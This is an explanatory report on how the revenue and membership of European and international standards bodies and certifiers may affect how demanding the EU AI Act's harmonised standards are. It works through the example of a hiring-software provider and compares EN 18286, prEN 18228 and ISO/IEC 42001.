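# How commercial incentives in standards bodies and certifiers shape AI safety requirements

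## Who writes AI safety standards, and what does a certificate mean?

A technical standard is a document in which interested parties agree on requirements for a product, a process or an organisation. Committees have long written standards for shipping containers and bicycle helmets, and for roughly the past decade they have also written them for artificial intelligence. Most of the organisations that run these committees, called standards bodies, are private. Their standards are generally voluntary, but laws, customers or insurers can require or reward compliance.

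The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies. Firms that sell AI in Europe therefore have a commercial stake in standards that no parliament votes on, as do the companies that earn fees by checking those firms. That stake might make the requirements weaker or stricter, or it might change very little.

These standards cover what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, or AI inside products that already need safety checks. They do not yet cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, the Commission had not requested standards for those models as of October 2026 and pointed to a voluntary code of practice instead.

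### From the law to the standard

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines, says that this includes CV filtering and candidate evaluation, and warns employers that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's high-risk status. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that ranks jobseekers for caseworkers at an employment agency. The tool does not qualify for the Act's exceptions for minor tasks, because its ranking directly affects which candidates the agency refers to employers. The Lyon company will have to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027.

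Those requirements are loose. Training data must be sufficiently representative, people must be able to oversee the system, and the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For software that ranks CVs, for example, the Act contains no minimum accuracy figure and no method for measuring accuracy.

A harmonised standard is supposed to fill this gap. It is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For high-risk AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National standards bodies then normally vote on each draft twice. The first vote, called the enquiry, also invites comments.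 *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by the JTC 21 secretariat, describes commenting as open to all interested parties through the national bodies. The second, called the formal vote, approves the final text.

European Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, but they neither draft nor vote. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission said that it checks whether a finished standard meets the requirements of the law and of the Commission's request, and that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that does. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry ended with a call for more openness.

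If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Citation gives what was a private document legal effect. A company that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only what the annex lists. The standard stays voluntary, so the Lyon company may ignore it and demonstrate compliance in some other way, but then it has to make the whole case itself.

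By late October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a set of requirements for an AI provider's quality management system, meaning the provider's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what it sells. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. BSI, the UK's national standards body, launched its edition on 23 July. Its announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), already advertised the presumption of conformity, which did not exist until the standard was cited nearly three months later. The announcement also spoke of conformity with the Act as a whole, although the standard deals with quality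 management.

So the Lyon company can rely on a cited standard for its internal procedures, but it still has only the text of the Act to follow on accuracy, training data and human oversight, the areas where an applicant might be harmed.

### Who may join a standards body

The main standards bodies differ in whom they admit.

Each country has one member in each of ISO and IEC, the two large international standards bodies. The member is usually a national standards body or an electrotechnical committee, and companies take part by getting their employees onto national delegations. ISO and IEC share a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which drafted ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes but not for how well any product performs.

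CEN and CENELEC also work through national bodies within Europe, so an engineer who wants to work on JTC 21's drafts applies through one. Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, their members publish it as a national standard, so the same text on quality management is sold in Britain as BS EN 18286 and in Germany as DIN EN 18286. Under an agreement with ISO, CEN can also adopt an international standard whole.

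ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, admits companies directly, alongside public authorities and universities. It is the third body that EU law recognises as a source of harmonised standards, though the Commission did not ask it for the standards on high-risk AI. IEEE is a New York-based professional association of engineers. People take part in many of its working groups in their own name, whoever employs them, while other groups have companies as members.

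Private certification schemes need no such membership. A scheme owner, which may be a charity, a trade association or a company, writes the rules and licenses certifiers to use them. It may write the rules alone or invite outsiders to comment. IEEE is both a standards body and a scheme owner, since it runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme for the ethics of AI systems.

### Who checks the system

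Conformity assessment is any check, by the maker or an outsider, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who does this before a high-risk system goes on sale. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Lyon company assesses its own system and no outsider examines it first, with or without a harmonised standard. The same applies to every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including education, employment, credit scoring and migration.

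*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out the self-assessment in three parts. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the screening software meets the high-risk requirements. Then it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. *EU AI Act conformity assessment explained* (Langley, 2026) lists the remaining steps as a signed declaration of conformity, the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, and an entry in an EU database. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment. If the software keeps learning from new applications, changes that the company planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

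Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, follow a different rule. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may either assess itself or go to a notified body, a certifier that an EU state has designated to carry out legally required checks. If no harmonised standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body. The Commission can also write substitutes for harmonised standards, known as common specifications. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system.

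AI inside products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure in that law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded this part of Article 43 in July 2026. It confirms that high-risk AI does not on its own oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. But some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

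| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | What a harmonised standard changes |
|---|---|---|
| Job screening and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider | The burden of proof |
| Biometrics (point 1 of Annex III) | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to assess itself | The burden of proof, and whether an outsider has to look |
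| AI in products with their own safety law | Whoever that law names | The burden of proof and, under some product laws, whether an outsider has to look |

A complete set of cited standards is therefore useful to a biometrics firm almost regardless of what the standards say, because it removes the need for an outside examiner. Notified bodies stand to lose that work, but they could also gain some. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other uses in points 2 to 8, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

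### What a certificate means

The Act does not require the Lyon company to get a certificate, so any certificate on its website is one it chose to buy, most likely for ISO/IEC 42001. The company pays a certifier, which reviews how the company manages its AI work and issues the certificate if the processes meet the standard. The certificate is evidence about the company's management, but it does not show that the software ranks applicants accurately or treats them fairly.

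ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The Commission examined whether the standard could meet the quality management requirement in Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, citing basic differences in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the two management systems. ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which will often be the organisation's own, whereas the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

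A certificate is also only as reliable as the certifier that issued it. Accreditation is a supervising body's formal approval of a certifier's competence and impartiality. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit or compete with the certifiers it supervises. Accreditation and designation as a notified body are separate decisions. To become a notified body under the AI Act, a certifier applies to a national authority. It can support its application with an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, with other evidence.

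In principle, the standards body writes the requirements, the certifier checks the client, the accreditation body checks the certifier, and the regulator enforces the law once the product is on the market, but in practice organisations combine these roles. BSI casts the UK's votes on international and European standards and sells the finished texts, and the same group runs a large certification business that audits clients against standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. Standards bodies also write the rules for accreditation, and in February 2026 the European Commission issued a decision on harmonised standards for that purpose.

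Some regulators, too, are responsible for both supervising AI systems and assessing them. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, which is the regulator, acts as the notified body. The Digital Omnibus gives a similar dual role to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises systems built by a provider on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is also responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need. The Commission assigns that work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the notified body performs badly. Even with a public authority in charge, the provider still pays the notified body directly.

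### Three suspected influences

Critics of this system suspect that how demanding the requirements are depends partly on where the money comes from, who sits on the committees, and how the votes are counted. Each of these suspicions is plausible but could be wrong.

The first incentive is income. National standards bodies sell standards, and the German body, DIN, lists its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). Certifiers depend on fees from the firms they check. The hypothesis is that standards bodies therefore prefer texts that many firms will buy and can satisfy, and that certifiers prefer not to fail paying clients. Both could also profit from strictness, because a longer standard that is harder to meet can mean more audit days. The hypothesis would be in doubt if certifiers that depend heavily on a few clients were no more lenient than others, or if publicly funded standards bodies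 produced much the same texts as those that depend on sales.

Companies that will have to comply with a standard can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while consumer groups and trade unions mostly cannot. The worry is that requirements get weaker where regulated firms dominate the drafting. This assumes that companies want weak requirements, and some may not. A firm that already tests its hiring software carefully has reason to want a standard that its sloppier rivals would fail. Comparing the requirements drafted by committees with different memberships could test whether the worry is justified.

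Voting rules might affect AI safety standards even if nobody's motives were suspect. Drafters who need broad agreement may settle for what the most reluctant participants will accept, and voting by country may favour companies present in many countries, which can argue their case in several delegations. But a high approval threshold also lets a minority block a weak draft. Researchers can test whether voting weakens standards by examining the record of changes between the first draft and the approved text. If the requirements are at least as demanding after the ballots as before, the voting rules are not what weakens standards.

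## How can one tell whether an AI safety standard is demanding?

The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, includes a drop test. A laboratory fits the helmet on a metal head, drops it onto an anvil at a set speed and measures how abruptly the head slows down. The helmet fails if the deceleration exceeds 250 times the acceleration of gravity. A second laboratory with the same equipment should get the same result. Under EU law, a notified body has to examine each model before it goes on sale.

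AI standards contain little that resembles a drop test, which makes it harder to judge their stringency, meaning how demanding they are. Five tests help:

- Coverage: which harms and which AI systems does the standard deal with?
- Level: does it fix how well a system must perform, or only a process the company must follow?
- Repeatability: would two competent assessors reach the same verdict on the same system?
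- Obligation: are its clauses mandatory or optional?
- Checker: who decides whether a company has met it?

The answers do not combine into a single score. For years the helmet test measured only straight-line impacts, although twisting of the head also injures the brain, so the standard was precise but did not cover twisting injuries. A standard can also set a fixed level that is too low to protect anyone.

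The AI standards ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are finished. A third, prEN 18228, is a draft ("pr" marks a European standard that is not yet final), and the German public could comment on it until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Test | ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | EN 18286 (quality management) | prEN 18228 (risk management) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | AI providers, mainly of high-risk systems; health, safety and fundamental rights | AI providers; health, safety and fundamental rights |
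| Level | None | None beyond the Act's own | The provider sets its own limits |
| Repeatability | Good on whether documents exist, weaker on whether the choices in them are right | Much the same | Good on whether a system meets the provider's limits, weaker on whether the limits are right |
| Obligation | Mandatory clauses, plus a list of controls that a company may leave out if it gives reasons | Mandatory clauses, plus optional guidance | Mandatory clauses, plus optional guidance |
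| Checker | A certifier, if the company wants a certificate | Usually the provider; a notified body in some cases | Usually the provider; a notified body in some cases |

The clauses of EN 18286 quoted below come from the October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part. The approved text may differ.

### Whose risk?

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 text of prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure when that damage can affect people. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

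The meaning of "risk" was also one of the Commission's reasons for ruling ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. Suppose the Lyon company's software ranks older applicants too low. If risk means a threat to the company's objectives, the fault matters because it could lead to lawsuits or lost customers. Under the Act, it matters because people lose a fair chance at a job, even if they never find out. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, but the assessment feeds into a system that serves objectives the organisation has chosen.

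The Commission's other reason, the difference in purpose, shows in the draft of EN 18286, where "quality" means fulfilling regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality also includes what customers expect. But a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have to start again, because an annex matches the draft's clauses to parts of that standard.

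EN 18286 covers only part of the Act. Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act, links it to Article 17. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by Adam Leon Smith, lists what that article requires, including procedures for design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A provider can have a risk management procedure and still not manage risk well enough to satisfy Article 9, which is the subject of prEN 18228.

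### Where the numbers should be

None of the three standards fixes how well an AI system must perform.

A company looking for a figure will not find one in the draft of EN 18286. Under the draft, the Lyon company "shall determine a strategy for compliance with regulatory requirements", which include the Act's requirement on accuracy. To meet that requirement, it may use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or "other technical specifications or solutions". No standard on accuracy has been cited yet. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of fall detectors relies on a technical solution it developed itself, based on an in-depth risk assessment. The Lyon company must therefore decide how to meet the accuracy requirement and document its decision, but it may have to develop the solution itself.

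prEN 18228 goes further. Providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", although the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Lyon company might decide that its software may wrongly reject qualified women at most two percentage points more often than qualified men. A competitor might allow ten points. Both limits are objective, in the sense that a test can show whether the software stays within them.

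To choose ten points, the competitor would have to follow the draft's process for setting criteria, under a policy for which its management is responsible, and take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft defines this as what is currently accepted as good practice, which need not include the latest research. Ten points would be hard to defend if most makers of hiring software already keep the gap small, but if few of them measure it, the state of the art would do little to limit the choice. How demanding the standard is would then depend partly on existing practice in the industry.

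### Would two assessors agree?

Two assessors would probably agree on whether the Lyon company has written criteria, a test plan and test results, and whether the software stays within the two-point limit, but they could easily disagree on whether that limit was the right one.

Fundamental rights are the hardest case. In the draft of EN 18286, severity "does not imply numerical measure", and the relevant considerations include how many people are at risk, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether those affected are under 18. These are sensible considerations, but two careful people can weigh them differently. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That description is fair, as long as the reader remembers that an assessor verifies only the processes.

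A supervising body could measure repeatability by giving two certifiers the same company file and comparing their findings. This would be more informative than arguing about wording.

### Mandatory clauses

In standards drafting, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Notes and annexes labelled "informative" add no requirements. The difference matters legally. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that a provider gains the presumption of conformity by complying with the mandatory clauses, as mapped in Annex ZA.

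The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 also use "shall". But much of its detail is in an annex of 38 controls, and an organisation may leave some out if it justifies doing so. Smith writes that a standard for the AI Act may not let the provider make arbitrary decisions of this kind, such as selecting from the ISO/IEC 42001 list. On this test, the European standard should be stricter.

But the European texts also leave some important matters optional. The draft of EN 18286 puts its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an informative annex. A note adds that verifying the controls on risks to these rights "can include" consultation with the people who might be affected. prEN 18228 does the same with its material on acceptable interference with fundamental rights, which is also in an informative annex. Mandatory clauses may also demand little, so counting the "shalls" in a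 standard is a poor way to measure how demanding it is. A company that must have a strategy, for example, is under much less pressure than one that must stay below a limit.

### Who checks

For a hiring tool, this test nearly reverses the ranking. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must have an outside certifier audit it, whereas the Lyon company can apply EN 18286 and prEN 18228 without any outside check before the software goes on sale. The standard the Commission rejected may therefore bring more outside scrutiny of the company than the one it cited.

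Outside assessments can also differ in what they examine. For AI in products that already need third-party assessment, BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) lists assessment and surveillance of the quality management system, review of the technical documentation, and verification of AI models and datasets. Only the first resembles a management system audit. The same slides present EN 18286 certification as one potential route to presumed conformity. Under the Act, the presumption comes from following the cited standard, and a certificate is at most evidence that a company has done so.

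### What the Commission looks for

For its review of each finished standard, the European Commission told the Ombudsman, it would use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC and originally written for outside consultants. The main criteria are these:

- The requirements are consistent with EU law, and the standard neither interprets the law nor repeats it unsuitably.
- The text is clear enough "to leave no room for arbitrary choices".
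- Tests are reproducible and suitable for showing objectively that a product complies.
- Requirements apply to the product's design and properties, and not to a company's competence or resources.

Most of this concerns repeatability. The Commission also said it would assess whether a standard guarantees a level of protection in line with the law's essential requirements. But where the law demands only "appropriate" accuracy, a reviewer has little to measure a standard against.

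In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried out the checklist by reviewing every draft standard for the Act. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how the standards fitted together, and how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission's summary does not specify whether the requirements were too detailed or not detailed enough.

EN 18286 fits poorly with the criterion about products. The draft has whole sections on management responsibility, resources and staff competence, which the checklist would exclude, yet the Commission still cited the finished standard. The likely reason is that Article 17 requires a quality management system, and any standard for one has to set requirements for the company.

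prEN 18228 will be a harder case. If two competitors may set different limits for the same harm, a reviewer could reasonably call that an arbitrary choice. A reviewer could also reply that the draft's rules for setting limits remove the arbitrariness. The Commission's decision on whether to cite the finished standard will show how much weight it gives to the criterion.

### Why leave the numbers out?

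The missing numbers have several innocent explanations, some of them good, so the absence of numbers alone does not prove that companies kept them out.

Articles 9 and 17 of the EU AI Act require a risk management system and a quality management system, so the standards supporting them were always going to describe procedures. The standards supporting Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, are a fairer place to look for missing performance levels.

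Measurement methods may not be ready. Article 15 of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators knew the existing ones were incomplete. Hiring software, for example, is hard to evaluate because an employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. Nobody can therefore fully check the software's ranking of applicants. Measures of fairness can also conflict. If two groups of applicants differ in the share who are qualified, software generally cannot select both groups at the same rate and also make errors at the same rate for each.

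The same risk management standard also has to apply to uses as different as a CV-ranking tool and software that helps control a power grid, and an error rate that is tolerable in one could be disastrous in the other. Smith lists this among the challenges in drafting EN 18286: balancing detailed guidance with adaptability across systems, sectors and company sizes.

The sentence in prEN 18228 about objective criteria and unspecified risk levels closely follows one in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. This counts against the idea that AI companies lobbied for that sentence, though it does not show why the committee kept it or how it got into the medical standard.

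Finally, some people think that acceptable risk is a political question, and that a private committee has no mandate to decide for the public how many qualified applicants a machine may wrongly turn away. Public bodies have sometimes made such decisions. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. The rule is crude, but it shows that an authority can set a number for hiring without waiting for perfect measurement.

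In Europe, however, Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not say what level is acceptable. The draft standard does not either, and leaves the decision to the provider. This is a problem under the mandate argument, because the provider, which has a product to sell, has the weakest public mandate of all.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to a different expectation, so evidence could separate them.

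If standards lack limits because measurement is immature, they should contain limits wherever measurement is mature. Face recognition would be a good test, since the US standards agency NIST has been comparing systems' error rates since 2000. If standards set no limits for face recognition, that would suggest another reason. If they lack limits because AI uses vary so much, a standard for a single use, such as hiring, should be more specific than one for all high-risk AI.

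The mandate argument would be more credible if consumer groups and trade unions on the committee also opposed fixed limits, or if drafters readily adopted limits once a public authority had set them. It would look more like a pretext if the only people making it worked for companies that would have to comply.

The most direct evidence of commercial pressure would be a limit that appeared in an early draft and disappeared after objections from firms whose products would have failed it. Someone would still need to check whether the objections were technically sound, because a firm with a selfish motive can be right that a test is bad. Drafting records might also reveal a firm pushing for a limit that it already met and its rivals did not.

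The finished text of a standard does not show why a clause lacks a numerical threshold. To find out, researchers would need the successive drafts, the comments on them and the employers of the people who commented. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also said that it must refuse access to the preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC. By comparing the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 with the approved standard, outsiders can still see which requirements changed, but not who wanted the changes.

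## How do standards bodies earn their money, and what does that reward?

The Commission cited commercial interests to keep CEN-CENELEC's drafting papers closed, but those interests vary a lot between standards bodies. ISO gets its income from national members' fees and document sales. BSI also sells documents, but it earns about seven times as much from certification, testing and training. Both help produce AI standards, so if income influences requirements, its influence should differ between the two.

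### Who earns what

The figures for the two international bodies come from ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*, which covers 2024, and IEC (2026), a performance report on 2025. The British figures come from BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*, and the German figures come from DIN's 2025 accounts and its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

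| Body and year | Total | Membership fees | Sales of standards | Certification and testing | Grants and other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2024 | CHF 49.9m | 22.6m (45%) | 22.0m (44%) | None | 5.3m for funded projects (11%) |
| IEC, 2025 | CHF 36.1m | 13.2m (37%) | 17.2m (48%) | 5.2m (14%) | 0.5m (1%) |
| BSI, 2025 | £748.9m | Not listed separately | £85.6m, including related advice (11%) | £601.3m, including training and supplier audits (80%) | £62.0m from consulting (8%) |
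| DIN, 2025 | €74.7m in revenue | €9.8m | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | About €11.6m in public grants |

The DIN row has no percentages because some fees and grants may fall outside the revenue figure. DIN says its main source of money is sales of standards, publications and services.

ISO and IEC sell their standards mostly through other organisations. Two-thirds of ISO's sales income is royalties from national bodies that sell its standards. IEC makes only "passive sales" from its own shop so as not to compete with its members, and passes part of its royalties on to them. *Is it really all about the money?* (Kanevskaia, 2024), a legal commentary, points out that national bodies in Europe also set the prices of harmonised standards. It cites an estimate that CEN gets only about 4.6% of its financing from selling them. The national bodies therefore have the strongest interest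 in sales, and they also vote on the texts.

By contrast, standards are a small part of IEEE, which earns most of its money from journals and conferences. It lets anyone read several of its AI ethics standards for free. It can hardly have written those standards to sell them, although it can still earn fees from its CertifAIEd certification program.

ISO does not certify anyone. When the Lyon company buys an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the fee goes to the certifier, and ISO at most sells a document. IEC earns income from running four conformity assessment systems, whose members do the certifying. More than 200 certifiers and several hundred laboratories in these systems test products once and issue certificates that most countries accept. Each system has its own management and accounts, which IEC combines with the rest of its accounts. CEN and CENELEC own the Keymark, a voluntary product mark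 that independent certifiers award. DIN is linked to certification through DIN CERTCO, a company in the TÜV Rheinland group that carries DIN's name.

BSI sells certification directly. One division develops and sells standards, and two others certify, test and train. Each division has its own president, but all three answer to the same board and chief executive. BSI says that sales of standards, certification, training and advice fund its work as the national standards body. It has no shareholders, so its profits stay in the group. Separate divisions may well stop an auditor from pressuring a committee secretary, but the group still earns more when a standard creates audit work.

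### What sales reward

A standards body that cared only about sales would publish many standards, write each one for as many buyers as possible, and revise them often enough that customers had to buy again.

ISO published 1,533 new standards in 2024. IEC published 622 in 2025, its highest number in five years. IEC also sells "redline" versions, which mark changes since the last edition, as well as versions with commentary and versions that merge a standard with its amendments. These versions made up about a third of its secretariat's gross retail sales in 2025, and most of them would have no buyers if standards never changed.

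Wide adoption matters more for how strict a standard is. ISO/IEC 42001 has a far bigger market than a standard for, say, makers of face recognition software would have. But it is hard to set numerical limits in a standard that broad, so the incentive to sell widely indirectly makes fixed performance levels less likely. On the other hand, a publisher that wants more titles to sell could follow the general standard with a dozen narrower ones, each with its own limits. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

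Strict requirements also might not reduce a publisher's sales much, because a company has to buy a standard to find out whether it can meet it. If the Commission has cited the standard, the presumption of conformity gives every affected firm a reason to buy a copy, however demanding the text is. A voluntary standard gives firms no such legal reason to buy, and a reputation for being hard to meet could put them off. So any pressure from sales towards lenient requirements should be stronger for ISO/IEC 42001 than for EN 18286. EN 18286 does look stricter on mandatory clauses, but the Commission's request would explain that just as well.

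Buyers may also want some rigour. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports on 861 responses from users of standards, who gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting them. They cited regulatory compliance and suppliers' requirements as reasons for day-to-day use. If those answers are honest, a standard that did nothing for safety would lose some of its appeal. But one would expect people to give those answers, and a survey cannot show how many would pay for a stricter standard.

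DIN's lobbying shows its interest in sales more plainly. According to its Lobbyregister entry, DIN spent between €1.13 million and €1.14 million on lobbying in 2025 and argued, among other things, that German legislation should refer to standards more often. Every such reference creates customers. Asking for wider use of standards is different from asking for weak ones, but when a legislature leaves a number to a standard, it gives up the chance to set that number itself, as happened with accuracy in the AI Act.

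Standards bodies do not pay the experts who draft standards on their committees, and the experts get no royalties. IEC says it has little control over how many standards it publishes each year, because the countries on its technical committees decide when a text is ready. A sales motive could therefore influence the text only indirectly, through the staff who support the committees or the national bodies that choose which projects to back. BSI chooses some topics itself, but not always to increase sales. For example, its 2025 standard on protective equipment that fits women and other poorly served workers is free.

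### An audit compared with a document

DIN (2026) sells the draft of prEN 18228 from €173.40. The Lyon company would probably buy it from AFNOR, the French national standards body, at a different price, but the German price is adequate for a comparison.

Suppose the company also pays a certifier to audit it against the standard, which the law does not require. As round numbers for illustration, assume six auditor days in the first year and two in each of the next two, at €1,200 a day. The certifier then takes in 10 × €1,200 = €12,000 over three years. A standards body would have to sell 69 copies of the draft to take in as much.

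The difference in profit is smaller than the difference in revenue, because a certifier has to pay its auditors, whereas another copy of a finished document costs almost nothing to supply. SQS's *Course of Business* puts the Swiss certifier's profit before interest, tax and depreciation at 2.9% of its 2025 revenue. At that margin, the €12,000 yields a profit of about €350, the price of two copies. At BSI's underlying operating margin of about 8%, it yields about €970, the price of between five and six copies. An extra client probably adds somewhat more profit than these averages suggest, since the certifier has already paid for its offices and software. Even so, the advantage of certification comes less from the profit on each client than from the number of clients and how often they return.

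Certification clients return on a schedule. SQS's *Corporate Report 2025* links the company's record sales in 2024 to a "recertification year", when many clients were due for a full new audit. Revenue then fell by about 3% in 2025, to around CHF 49 million, which is still almost exactly ISO's total income in 2024.

The certification business benefits from requirements that auditors can check repeatedly, such as those for records, staff training, internal reviews and management decisions. AI management systems are full of these. But fixed performance limits can also bring in testing work. IECEE, the IEC system for electrical equipment, issued 134,387 test certificates in 2025. Certifiers therefore have no general reason to oppose numerical limits in a standard, but they do have a reason to want mandatory clauses, outside checks and plenty of evidence to examine. On the five tests of stringency,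 certification income pushes towards more obligation and an outside checker, but has no clear effect on the level of protection. A very strict limit might bring extra audits or drive clients away, and a certifier could keep those clients by applying the limit leniently.

BSI's medical business shows that stricter rules can increase a certifier's income. When the EU replaced its directive on medical devices with a more demanding regulation, manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. BSI reports that this transition had "fuelled" its regulatory division for several years, and that the division's growth suffered when the transition slowed in 2025. Increased demand for AI assessment and certification made up for some of the loss. BSI also planned to sell training and other help with the new editions of ISO 9001 and its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001, due in 2026.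 In the medical case, however, legislators made the rules stricter, and BSI's income from the change is not evidence that it had asked for it.

SQS is less happy about requirements that apply to itself, and complains that accreditation bodies and private certification authorities keep adding to its administrative work. A certifier can earn money from the demanding rules its clients face, but has to pay to meet the ones that apply to certifiers.

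BSI's income from selling standards could also conflict with its income from assessments. It is preparing to become a notified body under the AI Act, and notified bodies may lose biometrics work once the harmonised standards are complete. On the figures above, a group that sold a biometrics firm a copy of prEN 18228 but lost a €12,000 assessment would be much worse off, so it would earn more if the set of standards stayed incomplete. However, BSI says it helped to advance the European quality management standard, which does not fit that motive particularly well. In any case, the incentive would affect how soon the standards are finished more than how strict they are.

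### Fees, sponsors and grants

Ordinary membership fees seem unlikely to make DIN attentive to its large members, though fees are supposed to have that effect on standards bodies. DIN had 4,193 member organisations in April 2026, and dividing its 2025 fees among them gives about €2,300 each, so losing one company would barely affect its income. ISO has 172 members, and those from larger economies pay more, so losing a big one would hurt its finances.

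Companies may have more leverage inside a single committee. DIN charges by the number of seats an expert holds on its committees. A large company pays €1,350 for one or two seats and up to €16,200 for fifteen or more, while a member company with up to 2,000 employees pays nothing for an expert's first two. When DIN runs the secretariat of a CEN or ISO committee, it calculates the cost separately and covers it through service contracts with interested companies and institutions. If only a few sponsors pay for a secretariat, losing two could stop its work, even though the sum is trivial for DIN as a whole.

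Airbus gave DIN between €180,000 and €190,000 for standardisation in 2025, which was more than half of all the donations DIN received but about a quarter of one percent of DIN's revenue. It is harder to establish what a sponsor gets in return, and it need not be a weaker standard. An aircraft maker has good reasons to want strict requirements for its suppliers' parts.

Public grants support other interests. The German justice and consumer protection ministry gave DIN just under €1 million for the office of its consumer council. The environment ministry gave about €1.35 million, partly for an office that coordinates environmental concerns across committees. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia put between €220,000 and €230,000 into AI standardisation. In its annual report for 2025, DIN's information technology committee says the economics ministry's funding for DIN helped it to advance new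 topics.

Where grants like these have any effect, they probably make standards more demanding, mainly by widening what the standards cover. A consumer office can draw attention to a harm that no paying company raised. But governments also want to promote their industries. The largest grant on DIN's list, more than €3.4 million from the economics ministry, was for technology and innovation transfer.

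### Who should pay to read the law?

Sales depend on copyright, which lets a standards body decide who can get its texts and at what price. That control became awkward once the EU's highest court began to treat harmonised standards as part of the law.

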